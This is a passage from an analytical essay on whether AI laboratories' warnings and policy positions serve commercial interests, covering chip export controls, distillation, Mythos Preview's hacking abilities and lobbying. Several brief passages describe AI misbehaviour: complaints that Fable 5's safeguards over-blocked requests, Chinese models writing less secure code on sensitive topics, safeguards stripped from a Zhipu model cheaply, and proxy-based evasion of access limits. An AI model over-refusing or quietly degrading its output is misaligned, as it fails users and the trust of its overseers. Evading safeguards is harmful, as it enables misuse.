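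| Chips for other countries | Put more countries in the most favoured group and remove limits on how much computing power they can buy | Cut the size of the orders that a middle group of countries can place without review |
| Chinese models | Ban risky ones from data centers in the most favoured countries | Have the government test powerful models, "foreign or domestic" |
| Model weights | Any controls should also promote American models | Restrict exports of "certain model weights" |

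OpenAI (2025) complained that DeepSeek was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". State control is a security concern, but subsidy is a trade complaint, and free availability is a disadvantage only to competitors. OpenAI also asked the government to apply "a commercial growth lens" to export policy and seek a larger market share for American AI.

In the same document, OpenAI used China to argue for fewer rules on its own work. It asked for relief from state AI laws, arguing that Chinese companies could ignore them. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted works, and warned that without this right "the race for AI is effectively over". When a threat always supports the policy a company would want anyway, that is a sign of selective emphasis. But the administration had asked for ways to preserve American dominance, so anyone answering would have been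 tempted to mention China often.

Anthropic (2025) was more restrained about DeepSeek. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. But it also wrote that DeepSeek did not yet have abilities that mattered directly to national security. A company that only wanted to frighten customers away from a competitor would have left that out.

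### Chip export controls

Amodei made the security case for chip controls in early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. DeepSeek had spent relatively little on R1, and some people concluded that the controls were pointless. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year for every developer, so those with more chips still get better models. He argued that efficiency therefore makes each chip more valuable, and makes it more important to keep chips from an adversary. He called the controls "quite essential".

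If he is right, the controls also help Anthropic sell its models, because they make its Chinese competitors' models worse. They may help Anthropic get chips too, because when chips are scarce, those that China can't buy are available to American laboratories. Anthropic was short of computing power as recently as the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a post on its recommendations, gives both national security and economic prosperity as reasons for the controls.

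Chip controls restrict civilian uses as well as military ones. The same chips can help to design a weapon or answer questions about a holiday rental, and US officials can't allow one use and forbid the other once the chips are in China. Anthropic wanted to control the H20 chip because it is good at generating text, which developers need for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. But AI companies also generate text to serve paying customers, so a ban on the H20 limits what Chinese companies can sell as well as what they can train.

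The two laboratories disagreed about chip exports to third countries. Anthropic worried that chips would be smuggled on to China, and noted that buyers in the middle group could order about $40 million worth without review. OpenAI wanted no limit for buyers in friendly countries. Two months later it announced a large data center in the United Arab Emirates, so looser rules suited its plans. Anthropic's proposal fits the stated threat better, since restricting exports to China does little if the chips can reach it through another country.

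In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted another way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. The new rule requires a data center to have a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing limits, and credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Anthropic's March 2025 requests on chips had covered sales and smuggling but not rental.

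If officials have good reason to stop a company from buying chips, they have much the same reason to stop it from renting them, so this part of the rule follows from the older controls. The Chinese threat alone makes it harder to explain another part, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Brazilian cloud company may need a licence to equip a data center in Brazil when an American competitor there does not. Officials may trust American companies more to keep chips out of Chinese hands, but the exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

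The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Cloud and server companies bear that cost, and the laboratories may benefit if some of the capacity comes back on the market.

### Complaints about distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT and other models. They used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and shared subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

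The agencies accept that distillation in general is "a legitimate and useful technique". They object to its scale here, the deception, the breach of the American companies' terms of use, and the time and money that the Chinese companies saved. Most of this is commercial harm. It becomes a security matter if the copied abilities are dangerous, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. It is also a security matter if one thinks that American security depends on keeping a technological lead, though by that reasoning almost any lost sale would be a security problem.

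OpenAI's objection to distillation is awkward because its 2025 submission defended training on copyrighted books and articles on the grounds that its models "learn from the works and extract patterns". A company that distills GPT could describe its own work the same way. The better objection to the Chinese campaigns is that the companies got access by deception. Blocking proxy accounts, or sharing information about them as Banks and Schiff's bill would allow, would address the deception without restricting much else.

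OpenAI's and Anthropic's own terms forbid any customer to use a model's answers to develop competing models. An American startup that paid full price and hid nothing would break this rule just as Moonshot did, so the rule can't be meant only to protect the country from China.

Chinese laboratories would still get American help if distillation stopped. American data-labeling firms sell them about $500 million of training data a year, according to a *Forbes* report that the House chairs cite (Bot Mutiny).

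### Banning Chinese models and restricting open weights

OpenAI's 2025 request for a ban on Chinese models attracted the most criticism. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI’s Manifesto* (2025) called it protectionism in "democratic garb" and said it repeated an argument Washington had already made about Huawei and TikTok. The request was narrower than "ban" suggests. OpenAI listed the ban among security requirements for data centers in favoured countries and applied it to Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks", giving the theft of intellectual property as an example.

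OpenAI's privacy argument for banning Chinese models was that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but it doesn't apply to a copy of the model on somebody else's servers. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it meant the online service, the downloadable models or both. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on servers in the United States. A ban covering such uses would have removed a cheap competitor without protecting anyone's data from Beijing.

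Downloaded models can be risky for other reasons. The House chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. That finding supports keeping such models out of government systems and power grids, which is roughly what the chairs recommend. In their July letter to DoorDash (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026), the chairs accepted that American companies may have ordinary business reasons to use the models.

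The chairs' most alarming evidence supports a ban less well. They write that someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, for a few thousand dollars. Bot Mutiny reports that doing so for about $4,400 cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The chairs also describe an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Criminals don't follow American procurement rules, so stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would do nothing about this danger. An American open-weight model of equal ability would pose the same danger.

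Restrictions on publishing weights would address that danger directly, but only where American law applies. They could stop Meta from releasing a model, but Zhipu would keep releasing its own. Customers could then switch to Chinese models, so OpenAI and Anthropic would gain most if the government banned those too.

Congress, by contrast, seems to favor more competition from American open-weight models. The chairs want an initiative to build them, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the problem partly as companies having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A September bill would promote American open models while publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts worked, OpenAI and Anthropic would face more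 cheap competition at home, so lawmakers acting for the laboratories would be unlikely to have chosen this remedy.

### Companies that profit from open sales and open models

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI laboratories train models on, and has argued against export controls for years. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had been "a failure". (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported his resignation in November.) He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 percent, and that Chinese chip makers had used the opening to improve. He thought the United States would be safer if Chinese developers kept depending on American chips. In April 2025, the US government had started to require licences for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

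Huang's argument could be right, depending on how quickly Huawei and others can replace Nvidia's products, which Nvidia probably knows more about than most of its critics. But Nvidia's commercial interest seems to have misled it, or at least its audience, about smuggling. When Anthropic warned in April 2025 that smugglers were getting chips into China, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China. That is a substantial amount, given that Anthropic's March submission projected that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027.

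Meta's position changed along with its business. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, explaining that Meta could give its Llama models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to AI. He also argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, whose spies would steal them anyway. A year later Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory to build superintelligence. Zuckerberg then wrote, citing safety, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". More capable models may be more dangerous to release, but Meta also has more to gain commercially from keeping them to itself.

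OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. After R1 appeared, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In March 2025 the company told the White House that the country needed both open and closed models, and it was less supportive than Anthropic of controls on weights. It released open-weight models that August. Both companies changed their stance on open weights at about the time their own plans changed.

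Investors also have a stake. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, wrote in June 2023 that open-source AI should be free to spread and compete. Six months later the firm led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open models. That investment came too late to have caused his view, but his firm already had money in other companies that stood to benefit.

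### Support from security agencies, and from Anthropic before it was rich

The NSA and the FBI sell no models and still make much the same case as the laboratories. This gives the laboratories' case some support, especially on distillation, where the agencies name companies and describe their methods. But the agencies aren't fully independent sources. The American laboratories hold the records of who used their models, so some of the evidence probably came from them. The House chairs also consulted frontier developers, and attribute to one of them the claim that Zhipu's model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in that field, which supports the warning but doesn't confirm that it matched Mythos Preview.

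The agencies' support also covers only part of what the laboratories have asked for. Their advisory against fraudulent accounts does not endorse the ban on Chinese models that OpenAI requested, or the restrictions on exporting weights that Anthropic requested. Governments also have economic aims. The agencies warn of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is an economic concern as well as a security one.

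Anthropic's defenders also reply, correctly, that it supported export controls before it had much revenue to protect. Amodei urged senators to secure the supply chain for AI chips in July 2023, the month DeepSeek was founded. Even in the third quarter of 2025, months after its submission to the White House, Anthropic earned only about a twelfth of what it earned a year later. So the company can't have adopted the policy because customers were leaving for Qwen, and the suspicion about timing is unfounded for chip controls.

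Early support doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because investors value a company for what it may earn later. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country and predicted AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027. A company that believed this had good reason to worry about foreign competitors before any had appeared.

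Anthropic's behaviour when the policy went against its financial interests is better evidence. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world, and it later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, though the cutoff also benefited Anthropic by making Claude harder to distill. Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In January 2026, after the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The sale would have benefited Nvidia, an Anthropic investor and supplier, and a company concerned only with its next funding round would probably not have criticised it.

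## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising

Testing rules and export controls could help an AI company by holding back its competitors, but a warning of danger might help it more directly, by making people want its product. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and writes that since the start of the generative AI boom, technology leaders have talked up the dangers of the systems they sell.

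### How a warning could sell a product

The argument rests on four claims. Buyers who hear that a model could do great harm conclude that it must be very capable. Customers and investors spend more when they expect more capability. Letting only a few organizations use the model makes others want it more. A company that admits its product is dangerous looks more responsible than one that doesn't, which matters to a bank choosing a supplier.

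Only some dangers suggest that a product is good. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses the laboratories of "doom trolling" and imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. The report wouldn't sell more trucks, because the risk of fire only makes a truck worse. A model that can break into computers is different, because the same skill finds security flaws that need fixing. So if warnings are advertisements, companies should talk mostly about dangers that come with useful skills and say little about defects. Laboratories talk about both. Altman told the Security Council that people could lose control of AI, which seems unlikely to attract customers, although a machine that could escape control does sound powerful.

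If the other steps are right, sales or investment should rise after a warning by more than the model's abilities alone would explain. A company that restricts access to create scarcity should lift the restriction when it is ready to sell widely, whether or not the danger has passed. And buyers should think better of the company that gave the warning, rather than worse of AI in general.

A company may also warn people because it has seen something alarming. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later ones months ahead. Their warnings are therefore often about abilities that nobody else can check yet. Outsiders can check these warnings later, and enough time has passed to check them for two models that their developers held back.

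### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. The company withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

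MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought OpenAI's decision was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought its readers should worry about companies that hint at dangers without giving evidence for them. But OpenAI's announcement was more hesitant than a stunt would need to be. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

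OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of them.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported a Cornell experiment in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that the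 last increase in size had made the text only slightly more convincing.

OpenAI was therefore right about what the model could do, but the harm it feared hadn't appeared after nine months. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear "a misplaced worry" but credits it with teaching OpenAI to release models gradually. Clark, quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), still expected well-founded forecasts of harm to come true eventually, but thought forecasters had a poor record on when the harm would come, how widespread it would be and how severe. Willison added that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

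OpenAI had nothing to sell when it warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, so the warning is hard to explain as advertising to customers. It could still have been advertising to investors, since OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the following month and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. But Microsoft didn't need the warning to know that GPT-2 was good, because OpenAI had published the model's record scores on standard language tests in the same announcement.

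Releasing a model can also serve a company's interests. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, Altman proposed that the company give away a model about as good as GPT-3. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So we can't infer much about a company's motive for holding back a model without knowing how releasing it would have affected the company.

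### Claude Mythos Preview and who could use it

Anthropic had a lot to sell by April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later led Amodei to ask for a power to block releases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described AI that could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

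Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them a total of up to $100 million in free usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it gave about 150 more organizations access to the model.

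A head start for defenders and a free trial for large customers would look much the same. JPMorganChase is the sort of company that Anthropic wants as a customer and that hackers attack. The donations fit the safety explanation a little better, since volunteers who maintain free software are unlikely to become large customers, but the donations were also small and good for Anthropic's reputation.

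How the restriction ended is more awkward for Anthropic. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. About a week later it launched Fable 5 for general use, together with Mythos 5. Burns gives the launch date in *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5* and reports that the government shut both models down three days later.

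Anthropic has since said that testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have been well advanced by June 2. Perhaps the final tests went better than Anthropic expected, or Fable 5 with its safeguards helped hackers much less than Mythos Preview did. But a company that wanted to keep the model's reputation for danger until it went on sale would have written much the same thing.

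### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

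The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

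Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), which quotes Mozilla's account. Some of the difference may come from how Mozilla ran the two searches. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla's engineers said they hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, though the speed was new to them.

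Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer program used in many other products, had a less impressive experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he calls the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He never got to use the model himself, but received a report with five findings: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. Five findings in one program are too few to judge a model by, and curl's developers are unusually careful. In October they prepared to fix 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, one of them rated high severity, but Stenberg didn't say in his announcement who or what had found them.

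Anthropic's April announcement gave no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out to be false alarms like his three. A tool that reports a thousand flaws is much less useful if 900 are false, because people have to check them all. Anthropic supplied a figure in May. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real. Only 62.4 percent were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Applying that share to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so the claim of "thousands" still holds.

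After almost five months, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared these figures with Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. Maintainers had fixed 202 flaws and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports, which made him doubt the company's true-positive rate, by then 91.4 percent. The comparison is a bit unfair, because withdrawing a bad report takes less time than fixing a real flaw. The withdrawn reports were only 9 percent of the 2,736 on the ledger. But most of the rest were still unresolved, and many had already passed Anthropic's checks, so a 9 percent failure rate at that stage isn't reassuring.

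Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws while its ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has its own interest in the subject. He still thinks tools like Claude are extremely useful for finding flaws.

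Schneier had become more critical by June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it isn't true that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The AI Security Institute's April results contradict him on Anthropic's older models, but his claim is stronger if he means OpenAI's. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" the institute's forecast that hacking ability would double every 4.7 months. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details is also fair, although publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers.

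Anthropic's claims about Mythos held up better than OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. Outsiders confirmed that the model was a large improvement, but its severity ratings were inflated. It is much harder to judge whether a public release in April would have set off a wave of attacks, because there was no such release.

### Altman's bomb shelter

Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance in April that Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and will sell them "a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a few.

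Altman, who competes with Anthropic, has also warned of AI's dangers many times. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He criticized Anthropic for holding back a model, though OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for nine months, and days later he published his remark about "a misplaced worry". But the 2015 post helps to clear him of his own charge, because he wrote it months before he helped found OpenAI.

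Cybersecurity is unusual because the product that creates the threat can also protect against it. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, passes on an argument by Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos did better in the British tests the more tokens it used. If that continues, a company that wants to be safe has to spend more on finding its own flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If an attacker would spend $50,000 on searching a bank's software, the bank has a reason to spend more than that, and the laboratory can earn money from both the attacker and the bank. If a stronger model then leads the bank to expect attackers to spend $100,000, its own spending should double.

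Anthropic sells this kind of protection. It launched Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, within weeks of the Mythos announcement. But OpenAI sells cybersecurity products too, and GPT-5.5's results suggest that attackers would soon have had strong models even if Anthropic had never built one. A company that expected attackers to get such models would have good reason to warn its customers, even though it would also profit from the warning.

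### How customers, investors and the public respond

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, which began six days before the Mythos announcement. The growth is consistent with warnings of danger attracting customers, but revenue figures alone can't show that they did. Mythos Preview can't have brought in much of the money, since only about 50 organizations had it until June and they started with free credits. Most of the growth must have come from models that anyone could buy. Publicity about Mythos may have drawn customers to those models, or customers may have bought them simply because they were good.

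OpenAI is a rough comparison. Its revenue stalled in the autumn, after Altman's alarming speech at the Security Council. Any sales the warning generated didn't make up for an unpopular product.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some evidence that warnings of danger make AI seem more capable, since headlines about AI catastrophe made participants think AI slightly more capable of causing one. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whether participants thought AI would be better at writing code, or how much they would pay for it. An experiment on advertising would have to show the same product to similar groups of buyers, with and without the warning, and then ask them to choose or pay.

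Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that safety talk works on engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who take it as a sign of diligence, but fails with the general public, who hear only that AI is dangerous. She doesn't cite a survey of buyers, and she thinks the first group would probably have trusted Anthropic anyway.

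She cites three polls about AI. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, a much larger share than a year before. Pew found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three quarters said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even though more people were using it. The polls show that people are worried, but not that the companies' warnings are the reason. Amodei attributes the worry to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, though it could still be correct.

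By the 1930s, airline advertisements avoided mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work because any of these might make people think of a crash, according to research by the historian Richard Popp that Gioino describes. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people, the rest of the industry stopped using the word "safe", according to an aviation security expert.

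Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks viewers will remember the message that AI companies are bringing on a dystopia but forget which company claimed to be careful.

The airline comparison has the same weakness as Newport's truck comparison. A plane's risk of crashing doesn't make it more capable, and the passenger bears that risk. A bank that buys a hacking model is mostly afraid of other people's hacking models, so hearing how dangerous such models are may well make it spend more. The comparison works better for an ordinary person deciding whether to let a chatbot read her email. If businesses and consumers do differ in this way, warnings would help Anthropic, which depends heavily on business customers, more than OpenAI, which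 has hundreds of millions of consumers.

The evidence on investors is thin. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay, but other news could have moved them. By contrast, the headline of The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claims that the companies' bankers wanted the fear toned down before the share sales. If they did, they thought frightening language had begun to put investors off, even if it had once attracted them.

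### What a warning can cost

The free credits cost Anthropic little. Their full price, $100 million, is less than 1 percent of the company's second-quarter revenue of roughly $11.6 billion, and providing the service costs less than that. Anthropic may have lost more in sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market for two months, but estimating that loss would require knowing how many customers would have paid the high price. If Anthropic's shortage of computing power had already begun in the spring, it couldn't have served them all, so holding the model back would have cost it less than it seems.

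Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that many users complained that the model's safeguards blocked too much. The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a change that it says "carries real costs for us with customers". A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen measures its customers wouldn't notice.

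The most serious harm to Anthropic from its warnings may have been political, and the company tells investors in its prospectus that its positions on safety can bring a backlash. To comply with the June export-control order, Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. It argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the flaws that the reported jailbreak had exposed. The order doesn't show that officials were punishing Anthropic for its warnings, but the company had spent two months telling governments that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release, and then had to persuade one of them that Fable 5 was no riskier than models its competitors were already selling.

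## Lobbying and campaign money spent against regulation

In June 2026, Anthropic had to persuade officials that one of its models was safe enough to sell. Technology companies pay lobbyists to do this kind of persuasion year-round. Critics who believe that AI companies understate the dangers of AI expect lobbying records to prove it. If they are right, the evidence should show companies asking for rules in public while arguing against them in letters and meetings that few voters hear about.

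An executive who believes that AI might cause a catastrophe can still oppose a particular bill because they think it would do more harm than good. To show bias, a critic has to find a company that describes the danger, or the need for rules, differently to the public and to officials.

### What lobbying reports reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

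The laboratories' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from a low base. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For the second quarter of 2026, Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia. These total $4.42 million, but the growth rate that the Project On Government Oversight reports implies about $6.1 million for the same quarter. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently, so their figures can't safely be compared.

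By either count, the sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's $1.97 million was less than 0.02% of its revenue that quarter. If a proposed test would cost the company $200 million in delayed sales, lobbying on that scale would pay for itself by making the test one percentage point less likely to be required. A company with a small lobbying budget may therefore still care about the outcome.

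In its quarterly lobbying report to Congress, a company discloses how much it spent, which subjects and bills its lobbyists worked on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, and who the lobbyists were. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company doesn't have to disclose which side it took, what wording it asked for or how much it spent on each subject, so readers can't tell from the report whether it wanted strict safety standards or none.

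Not all of the money is about safety. Anthropic's spending jumped in the first quarter while it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta also lobbies on content moderation, privacy and digital taxes. Broader counts of AI lobbying are also not limited to safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, and Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once that year. But software and services companies accounted for only 30 percent of those lobbyists. Many of the others worked for health care, finance and manufacturing firms, which mostly buy AI and may have quite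 different policy goals from the AI labs.

Spending reports don't record whether lobbying money was spent for or against regulation, so companies' letters are better evidence of what they ask for. The reports therefore can't support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The Project On Government Oversight article that quotes him also notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both of the first two quarters while asking for stricter rules than OpenAI did.

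### OpenAI and the European AI Act

In the spring of 2023, Altman toured world capitals and repeatedly called for global AI regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared those speeches with documents *Time* obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. OpenAI had asked officials to weaken significant parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, in ways that would have reduced its own obligations. Some of its proposed changes appeared in the text the European Parliament approved that June.

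OpenAI's most important request, which it made repeatedly in 2022, was that its general-purpose systems, including the text model GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, should not be labelled "high risk". That label brings strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

This is the clearest documented gap between what a laboratory told the public and what it told officials, and critics often cite it as proof of hypocrisy, but the two positions don't contradict each other. Altman wanted licences for models above a high threshold of capability, and GPT-3 was fairly weak even by the standards of 2023. He could sincerely have believed that GPT-3 needed little regulation and that its successors would need a lot. The European draft also applied the label mainly to particular uses, such as hiring, so OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it didn't fit a model with thousands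 of uses.

But a company that cared only about its sales would also have put the threshold just above the products it was selling. OpenAI emphasized different parts of its position to different audiences. It told people at its talks that it wanted regulation, and it told the Commission which regulation it opposed. The difference became public only because European law let a journalist request the documents. An American lobbying report would have shown only that OpenAI had discussed the bill.

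### Letters about state laws

The companies have had more chances to take a position on state legislation than on federal legislation, since Congress has passed so little. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener.

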